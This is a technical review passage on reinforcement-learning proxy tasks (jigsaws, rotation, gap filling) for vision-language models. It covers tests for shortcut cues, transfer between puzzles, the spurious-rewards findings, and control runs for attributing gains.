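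Ye and colleagues also designed questions that a model can't answer without the picture. A program draws labelled points on a grid and asks, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. It then moves that point sideways in a second picture, so the same question has a different answer. Training on these questions for 100 steps raised the 7B model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on pictures with more points than those in its training set. Accuracy fell to zero when grey canvases replaced the test pictures. After 30 steps, the model trained on real pictures had reached 74.0%, while models trained on grey canvases had gained almost nothing.

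The same tests would work for proxy tasks, although a blank picture won't always reduce the score to zero. Ye and colleagues correct for guessing with

share retained = (blank score − chance) ÷ (normal score − chance)

If a model scores 70% on a four-angle rotation task and 34% when grey canvases replace the photographs, it retains (34 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 20% of its above-chance accuracy. If the canvases keep the dimensions of the rotated photographs and the score is 50%, the model is probably using their shape. For a fill-the-gap task, the developer can show the model the four options without the photograph. A score well above 25% would mean that the options themselves reveal the answer.

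#### Blocking one cue

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can remove that cue and leave the rest of the question unchanged. To test for edge matching in a jigsaw, for example, they could cover a narrow strip around each tile. But the strip also hides part of the picture and makes it look unfamiliar, which could lower the score even if the model isn't matching edges. For comparison, they can cover an equal area in the middle of each tile. If covering the edges lowers the score much more, the model is probably relying on them.

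A developer can also add a cue on purpose to measure the damage it does. Ye and colleagues added a caption that gave away the answer to each training question, but kept the pictures, reward and amount of training the same. This cut the improvement in finding the right point by nearly two-thirds. A leaked answer can therefore keep a model from learning a skill even when the picture still contains everything needed to learn it.

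#### Changing the data source

A cue that comes from one camera, hospital or video format may disappear in data from elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than signs of disease. Testing it on new scans from the same hospitals could miss the problem, because those scans would contain the same cue.

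Wang et al. and Jeddi et al. tested their puzzle-trained models on new photographs from COCO, the same collection used for training. This shows that the models hadn't just memorised the training puzzles, but they may still have relied on a cue common to COCO pictures. A stronger test would use photographs from other cameras, saved with different compression. For text, the developer could use documents written after the model's earlier training ended, which the model can't have memorised.

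A lower score on new data doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut, because the new pictures may be harder. The developer can check this by comparing the trained model's drop in score with the untrained model's, if the untrained model scores far enough above chance for a drop to show.

#### Tracking reward and target accuracy

Finally, a developer can save copies of the model throughout training and plot its proxy reward alongside its accuracy on labelled target questions. The reward alone can overstate or understate progress. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with points on a grid, the training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on more crowded pictures kept improving until step 75. Stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost much of that gain.

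Their two longer runs on geometry questions, each 400 steps with real diagrams, show the opposite problem. The 3B model's benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but its score on finding a named point and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%. A developer who tracked only the benchmark would have missed this drop, so the plot should include a separate test of the skill the training is supposed to improve.

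Jeddi and colleagues found that a higher puzzle reward didn't always mean a better model. Jigsaw training with only the consistency bonus earned more puzzle reward than training that also gave less weight to repetitive groups of answers, but its benchmark average was lower (75.25 versus 75.70).

If the reward rises while target accuracy stays flat, the model may have found a shortcut, or it may have learned a skill that the target task doesn't need. To help tell which, the developer can compare checkpoints from before and after the two curves separate, testing them on blank inputs and on inputs with cues blocked. A shortcut is more likely if the later checkpoint keeps more of its score on blank inputs or loses more when a cue is blocked.

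## When proxy skill transfers to the target task

A model can learn a proxy task without using shortcuts and still get no better at the target task. For example, practice with rotated photographs might teach it how objects normally stand, while the target task is to count them. Whether practice on one task helps with another depends on what the two tasks share, and calculus can make this more precise.

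### A first-order account

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, P(θ) for its average proxy score and T(θ) for its average target score. The gradient ∇P lists how fast the proxy score rises as each parameter increases, and ∇T does the same for the target score. A small training step of size η along the proxy gradient changes the parameters by η∇P, so

change in target score ≈ η × (∇T · ∇P)

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, ∇P is (3, 4) and η is 0.01. The same step then has different effects on three possible target tasks:

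| Target task | ∇T | ∇T · ∇P | Change in target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 10 | +0.10 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −7 | −0.07 |

The proxy score rises by 0.01 × (3² + 4²) = 0.25 in all three cases, so we can't tell from a large proxy gain whether the target score will rise, stay the same or fall.

The formula predicts that if a small step on one task helps a second task, a small step on the second also helps the first, because an inner product is the same in either order. It also predicts that an equal mixture of proxy tasks has the average of their effects, because the mixture's gradient is the average of their gradients.

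The account holds only for small steps. Both gradients change as the model learns, so the effect of each step can change sign, and the total effect is the sum over all steps. Suppose the target gain after t hundred steps is 2t − 0.25t² points. The gain peaks at 4 points after 400 steps, falls to zero after 800, and is −5 after 1,000. A developer who tested the model only after 1,000 steps would conclude that the proxy was harmful, although stopping at 400 would have improved performance on the target task.

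Real training also doesn't follow ∇P exactly, because GRPO rescales and clips the updates and the optimizer usually adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Finally, a benchmark counts right answers, so a model can assign a higher probability to the right answer without its score changing.

### What one puzzle teaches about another

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each of their five tasks separately, then tested every version on all five. The last column gives the average over their 13 target benchmarks:

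| Training | Point matching | 2×2 jigsaw | Rotation | View matching | Gap filling | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.14 | 4.17 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | — |
| None | 0.02 | 3.16 | 18.64 | 47.32 | 20.96 | 54.87 |
| Point matching | 92.18 | 6.66 | 26.06 | 93.38 | 25.08 | 57.00 |
| Jigsaw (3×3) | 0.14 | 56.72 | 27.74 | 92.56 | 30.28 | 56.79 |
| Rotation | 0.12 | 6.72 | 99.70 | 88.72 | 32.56 | 56.67 |
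| View matching | 0.30 | 6.54 | 29.36 | 98.06 | 10.82 | 56.47 |
| Gap filling | 0.14 | 7.82 | 32.18 | 84.98 | 79.72 | 56.33 |
| All five | 89.94 | 54.00 | 99.74 | 97.72 | 80.00 | 58.31 |

Training on point matching raised the score on that task by 92 points but the average score on the target tasks by only 2.13 points. The model trained on jigsaws learned its task much less well, solving 31% of 3×3 puzzles, but its target average rose almost as much, by 1.92 points.

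Some of the apparent transfer between puzzles only raises scores to about chance. After training on point matching, the rotation score rose from 18.64% to 26.06%, but guessing would give 25%. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 5,000. If that was the number of test questions, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, so 26.06% is hard to distinguish from chance. The untrained model probably scored below chance because it kept choosing the same wrong angles or gave answers that the scorer couldn't read. Training on gap filling did raise the rotation score clearly above chance, to 32.18%.

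The untrained model was right 47% of the time on view matching, and training on any of the other four tasks raised this to at least 85%. Xie and colleagues suggest that all the tasks require a model to understand what a picture shows. But similar gains from such different tasks could also mean that the untrained model already had the skill and was losing points for some other reason, such as not comparing the pictures before answering.

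A skill may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same puzzle. The rotation model, trained on four angles, scored 99.70% on those but only 49.82% when the test had eight angles in 45-degree steps. Four of the eight were the angles it had trained on, so a model that got all of those right and all the new ones wrong would score 50%.

#### When practice makes another puzzle harder

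Training on view matching lowered the gap-filling score from 20.96% to 10.82%, far below chance. Xie and colleagues suggest that view matching, which alters colours and blurs pictures, may teach the model to ignore fine details.

Another possibility is that the model learned to choose the option that most resembles the picture shown, which works in view matching but not in gap filling. In gap filling, the right piece comes from the hidden part of the photograph. If the three wrong pieces come from the same photograph, much of what they show is still visible, so the model will tend to choose one of them. The scores fit this explanation, since the score fell less, from 17.66% to 13.60%, with half the photograph hidden, when the wrong pieces would be less visible.

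Training on gap filling had the opposite effect on view matching, raising the score from 47% to 85%. The first-order account predicts that transfer has the same sign in both directions, so it doesn't describe these full training runs, though it may describe their first few steps.

Jeddi and colleagues found less transfer with the 7B model and three puzzles. Their jigsaw score is the percentage of tiles in the right place:

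| Training | Jigsaw | Gap filling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 26 | about 18 | 25 |
| None | 25.59 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw | 36.65 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| Gap filling | 17.88 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Rotation | 25.55 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| All three | 36.83 | 48.6 | 83.2 |

Jigsaw training lowered the 7B model's rotation score by 19 points but raised the 3B model's by 9. The starting scores may explain much of the difference. The 7B model started well above chance on rotation, so it had a skill to lose, while the 3B model started below chance.

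Yet of the three puzzles, jigsaws improved the target benchmarks the most. Training on them raised the 7B model's average over nine image benchmarks from 64.88 to 67.78, compared with 67.21 for rotation and 64.80 for gap filling. Training on one puzzle can therefore hurt performance on another without hurting the target task.

### Harder puzzles

Wu and colleagues got larger gains on the target task from 3×3 jigsaws than from 2×2. Xie and colleagues also found that the harder version of a proxy task usually helped more. Their harder versions had six points to match instead of four, half of a photograph hidden instead of a quarter, and more strongly altered views. The exception was rotation, where 45-degree steps helped less than 90-degree steps.

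Guo and colleagues got mixed results with the 3B model. Each cell gives the target score after training on the easier version, then the harder one:

| Proxy task | What changed | MMBench | SEED-Bench | ImageNet, 200 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Stronger alterations | 69.27 → 77.89 | 61.90 → 65.00 | 61.78 → 61.31 |
| Position | 9 regions instead of 4 | 80.08 → 81.03 | 69.77 → 69.80 | 67.14 → 59.93 |
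| Rotation | 45-degree steps instead of 90 | 80.38 → 79.16 | 69.10 → 67.81 | 58.48 → 60.52 |
| Jigsaw | 9 tiles instead of 4 | 77.82 → 75.12 | 67.67 → 65.66 | not reported |

Guo and colleagues conclude that a proxy task should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A simple reason is that in GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. In the easy contrastive task, which has only two possible answers, the reward reached its maximum within about 50 epochs. If a model is right 99% of the time, only 5% of groups of five answers include both right and wrong ones, compared with 67% at 80% accuracy. Stronger alterations probably helped by keeping the task from becoming trivial so soon.

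The jigsaw results conflict more directly. Guo and colleagues described an all-or-nothing reward and sampled five answers per question, while Wu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues gave partial credit and sampled 16. Without partial credit, a model may learn little from a nine-tile puzzle except the answer format. The reward rule alone could therefore reverse the effect of difficulty, but nobody has tested both puzzle sizes under both rules.

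In the rotation task, the tilted outline left by a 45-degree turn may reveal part of the answer. In both studies, smaller steps reduced the average benefit on general picture questions, although they improved the ImageNet score.

In Wang and colleagues' Jigsaw-R1 experiments, the best puzzle size for training the 3B model also depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning. When it reasoned first, its average on the four target benchmarks was 60.86 after training on two-piece puzzles, 58.86 after three pieces in a line, 59.05 after four, and 58.79 after 2×2 puzzles. When it answered directly, training on larger puzzles gave better results. The model and photographs were the same, so advice about difficulty from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

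Guo and colleagues also tried jigsaw and position tasks with grids from 3×3 to 5×5 on the 7B model. All six of these harder versions improved its MMBench average, from 84.69 without training to between 85.27 and 86.17, a gain of 0.6 to 1.5 points. These averages give all 20 question categories equal weight. The untrained model's higher figure of 86.37 doesn't, so it isn't comparable. The ordinary 2×2 jigsaw added 1.4 points with equal weighting, so extra difficulty made little difference in either direction.

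### Larger models

Guo and colleagues report that gains shrink as models grow, while Xie and colleagues found slightly larger gains at 7B than at 3B. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks:

| Study | Benchmarks | Gain at 3B | Gain at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | MMBench | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | MMBench | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Four others | 6.5 | 5.1 |
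| Xie and colleagues | All 13 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Both studies found small gains at 7B on MMBench, where the untrained model already scored 83% to 86%. There may be little room to improve, since even the 3B model that Guo and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own answers reached only 84.9%. The studies agree fairly well on harder tests. On V*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the 7B model gained 5.8 points in Guo and colleagues' study and 4.7 in Xie and colleagues' study.

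The 5.1-point gain in the table came from a new proxy task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. In this task, the model sees a photograph and must pick out an altered view of it. Two of the options show other photographs, which the researchers used an image network to select for their close resemblance to the original. In a second new task, the model had to identify which of four patches was missing from the photograph. This task raised the same average by 3.7 points.

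Jeddi and colleagues trained three sizes of a newer model, Qwen3-VL, on jigsaws. The average over nine benchmarks rose by 2.6 points at 2 billion parameters, 2.9 at 4 billion and 1.9 at 8 billion. The gains did not shrink steadily as model size increased. However, none of the image studies trained a model larger than about 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

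### Mixing puzzles

Guo and colleagues found that training on all four tasks at once was no better than training on the best single task. Xie and colleagues' five-task mixture beat their best single task by 1.31 points. In Jeddi and colleagues' experiments, a mixture did slightly worse than jigsaws alone at 7B but better at 3B (60.44 versus 59.17).

The studies didn't give mixtures and single tasks comparable amounts of training. Xie and colleagues trained on mixtures for 2,000 steps and on single tasks for 1,000. Their target average rose only from 57.90 with two tasks in the mixture to 58.31 with all five. Jeddi and colleagues used less data for the mixture (40,000 questions) than for each single puzzle (82,783).

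The first-order account suggests a fairer comparison, with the average single task instead of the best one:

| Study | Untrained | Average single task | Best single task | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 3B, MMBench | 72.99 | 76.89 | 80.38 | 78.77 |
| Xie and colleagues, 3B, 13 benchmarks | 54.87 | 56.65 | 57.00 | 58.31 |
| Jeddi and colleagues, 7B, nine benchmarks | 64.88 | 66.60 | 67.78 | 67.01 |

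All three mixtures beat the average single task. A developer can identify the best single task only by training on each one and testing the results on labelled target questions. A developer who can't do this would do better, on average, with a mixture than with a task chosen at random.

The five-task mixture may have beaten the single tasks because it trained for twice as many steps, rather than because the tasks reinforce each other. The average single task added 1.78 points in 1,000 steps. At that rate, it would add 3.56 in 2,000 steps, close to the mixture's 3.44. Gains usually slow down as training continues, so variety may well have helped. A single-task run of 2,000 steps would show whether it did.

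Mixing can also improve performance on the puzzles themselves. The mixture used by Jeddi and colleagues included only 10,000 rotation questions, but the model scored 83.2% on rotation, compared with 70.8% after training on 82,783 rotation questions alone. In the five-task mixture, however, the share of 3×3 jigsaws solved fell from 31.16% to 10.14%, probably because jigsaws made up only a fifth of the training. That model still had the best average on the target tasks, which also suggests that puzzle skill and target skill are only weakly related.

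#### Changing the questions during training

A curriculum changes which questions the model trains on, or how much each one counts, as training proceeds. Wang and colleagues started with two-piece jigsaws, then used three-piece ones. With reasoning, the average score on the target tasks was 61.92, about a point higher than with two-piece puzzles alone.

Jeddi and colleagues weight each group of answers by its difficulty and variety, using the formula described earlier. They compared this curriculum with Observe-R1 and VCRL, two existing curricula that consider only the rewards. Their curriculum scored 67.78 over nine benchmarks, while the other two scored 65.12 and 65.22, barely above the untrained model's 64.88.

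The new curriculum's advantage looks smaller next to training without a curriculum. On the six benchmarks that allow this comparison, jigsaw training with the consistency bonus scored 75.25 without a curriculum and 75.70 with the new one. The scores for the older curricula, Observe-R1 and VCRL, work out to about 73.5. If those runs also kept the consistency bonus, the older curricula did worse than no curriculum at all, which accounts for most of the new one's advantage over them.

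### Resemblance to the target task

A proxy task might transfer better if its questions or pictures look like those in the target task. Similar questions seem to help a little. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 3B model, answering directly, averaged 73.18 on the target tasks after training on jigsaw questions about the relative position of two pieces, and 72.65 after training on questions about the position of every piece. They note that the first kind is closer to the target benchmarks, which include multiple-choice questions about spatial relations. But the difference is only half a point, and the two kinds also differ in difficulty and scoring.

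Wang and colleagues then changed the pictures. They made jigsaws from SAT, a collection of computer-generated indoor scenes that also serves as one of the four target benchmarks, and compared them with jigsaws made from COCO photographs:

| Source of the jigsaws | SAT score | Average of all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.50 | 69.59 |
| COCO photographs | 65.65 | 73.18 |
| SAT training scenes | 67.00 | 72.32 |
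| SAT training and test scenes | 67.40 | 72.29 |

Training on jigsaws made from the same kind of images as the target task raised the SAT score by 1.35 points but lowered the other three scores. Adding the test scenes, which is possible because jigsaws need no labels, raised the SAT score by another 0.4 points, or eight more correct answers out of 2,000. A hospital that cares only about its own scans might accept this trade-off, but the evidence for it is weak.

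Proxy training has a clearer effect when the proxy and target tasks use similar skills than when they use similar pictures. Among the five tasks from Xie and colleagues, point matching raised the score on DA-2K, a test of judging which of two points is closer, by 6.28 points. The other four raised it by 1.7 to 2.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that finding the same points in a distorted copy of a picture trains the model to use cues about three-dimensional shape. Some of the other benefits they describe depend on a small number of questions. For example, gap filling added 5.24 points on V*, which is ten more correct answers out of 191.

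A sensible match between a proxy task and a target task may not predict transfer. In the graph experiments, each proxy task appeared to transfer to a suitable target at 3B, but this pattern mostly reversed at 7B.

### Whether the puzzle itself caused the gain

A higher score on the target task after puzzle training could have several causes. The model practises the puzzle's content, but it also practises writing answers in a fixed format, and reinforcement learning may strengthen habits unrelated to the puzzle.

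Of the five puzzles Xie and colleagues tested, the weakest raised the target average by 1.46 points and the best by 2.13. The difference, 0.67 points, is a rough upper limit on the effect of choosing the right puzzle. Every puzzle produced more than two-thirds of the best gain. This shared gain could come from general practice at looking closely at pictures, or from training that had little to do with pictures.

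Jeddi and colleagues' full method raised the 7B model's average over six benchmarks from 72.91 to 75.70 when the model reasoned before answering. Ordinary GRPO on the same jigsaws raised it to 73.44. Training on the puzzles with a standard method therefore produced about 0.5 points of the 2.8-point gain, and changes to the method produced the rest.

Letting the untrained model answer directly, without writing out its reasoning, raised its score to 74.90, most of the way to the trained model's 75.70. When they also answered directly, the jigsaw-trained model scored 75.23 and the model trained on the mixture scored 76.03. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from training appears only when a model writes out its reasoning.

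The same problem affects their results on video. Training on jigsaws made from photographs raised the score on TempCompass, a test of understanding events over time, from 55.0 to 75.4. But the same model, before jigsaw training, scored about 72 when Wu and colleagues had it answer the multiple-choice part of TempCompass directly. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but most of the 20-point gain probably came from undoing the harm of a reasoning prompt rather than from transfer.

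To see where the learning happened, Jeddi and colleagues froze the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The average over nine benchmarks still rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.9 when the whole model could change. So about half of the gain didn't require changing how the model encodes pictures. The language model could still have learned to use the encoder's output better, so this doesn't show that the puzzle content was irrelevant.

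#### The spurious-rewards result

Research on mathematics gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained language models with rewards that were unrelated to correctness or that favored wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

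One explanation for the effect of random rewards is that GRPO's clipping rule keeps the updates from canceling out. Without clipping, they should cancel on average, because a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to get a positive advantage when a coin toss decides each reward.

Suppose the rule stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by 20% of its original value. If the token starts at 90%, the rule stops pushing it down at 72%. The upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so the rule never stops it from rising. A token that starts at 10% has limits of 8% and 12%, and both can apply. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues argued that in Qwen2.5-Math this was a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on mathematics.

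The effect didn't hold up generally. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test, most of the gains disappeared. Researchers have since proposed competing explanations:

- **Memorised questions.** Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
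- **A strong starting model.** Other researchers calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.
- **The prompt.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the prompt in one of these experiments left out the usual Qwen instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to this, so the starting score may have been artificially low.

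*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are and provide no information about the answers.

Later work uses the effect of random rewards as a measure of the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random and correct rewards to checkpoints from different points in an OLMo-2 model's training. Early pre-training checkpoints barely improved with either reward, while later ones improved with correct rewards. With checkpoints from mid-training, a separate stage that follows the main pre-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

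None of this shows that random rewards would improve a vision-language model. The clipping explanation wouldn't apply to training that uses each batch of answers for only one update, because the probabilities haven't yet changed when clipping is applied. Judging by the settings they describe, both Wang and colleagues and Jeddi and colleagues appear to train this way. But most image studies rely on Qwen models, and the mathematics results show that a higher score on one such model isn't enough to attribute the improvement to the reward.

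### Controls that would separate the causes

A control run keeps most of the training the same and removes one possible cause. For proxy tasks, the most useful ones are:

| Control | What the developer changes | What a similar target gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | A coin toss replaces the scorer's verdict | The model didn't need to learn the puzzle |
| Format-only reward | Any answer in the right format gets full reward | Better-formed answers caused the gain |
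| Supervised fine-tuning on the same images | The model imitates the known answers | Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary |
| A second model family | Another developer's model does the same training | The benefit isn't peculiar to one family |

Under GRPO, a format-only run stops learning once every answer follows the format, because all the rewards are then equal, while puzzle training continues. A random reward of 0 or 1 avoids this because the answers in a group still get different rewards. The random reward should be 1 about as often as the real scorer gives a 1 at that stage of training, so that the updates are of similar size.

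The five main image studies ran only some of these controls:

| Study | Random reward | Format only | Fine-tuning on the same puzzles | Second model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | InternVL2.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | No | Gemma3 |
| Xie and colleagues | No | No | No | MiMo-VL |
| Jeddi and colleagues | No | No | No | No, two generations of Qwen |

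The table covers the experiments in the papers' main results and in Guo and colleagues' appendix. In both comparisons with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on the same puzzles gave the better average on the target tasks. Fine-tuning also shows the model the images and answers, so seeing them can't explain the whole gain. But these comparisons don't show that the scorer's output mattered, because reinforcement learning with random rewards might also beat fine-tuning.

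Results from a second model family in each study also support transfer. Xie and colleagues raised MiMo-VL-7B's average over the 13 benchmarks from 63.77 to 66.65. Guo and colleagues raised Gemma3-4B's MMBench score from 78.30 to between 80.75 and 81.38, depending on the proxy task. Even the contrastive task helped Gemma, although its easy version had made Qwen2.5-VL-3B worse.

Gemma's results also help explain the 39-point gain in relation reasoning reported for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gemma started at 80.56 on those questions, and the four proxy tasks added between 0.6 and 3.8 points. Rotation, which produced the 39-point gain in Qwen, added the least. This supports the view that Qwen, before proxy-task training, was losing points for a reason unrelated to its understanding of images.

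Ye and colleagues' experiment with points on a grid, which is not a proxy-task study, included a grey-canvas run that was close to a format-only control. Its format reward rose from 0.87 to 1.00 over 30 steps, but its accuracy reward reached only 0.03. That model gained almost nothing on the test, so practice with the format can't explain what the model trained on real pictures learned.

A control can also reward a consistent but meaningless target. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for attending to the important part of a picture, and a control that replaces that part with a random set of patches. The patches cover the same total area and stay the same every time that picture appears. For rotation, a developer could similarly give each photograph a fixed but arbitrary "correct" angle, unrelated to how far the program turned it. The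 model could then earn more reward than chance only by memorising photographs. If its score on the target task rose as much as with the true angles, learning to recognise rotation couldn't have been the reason for the gain.
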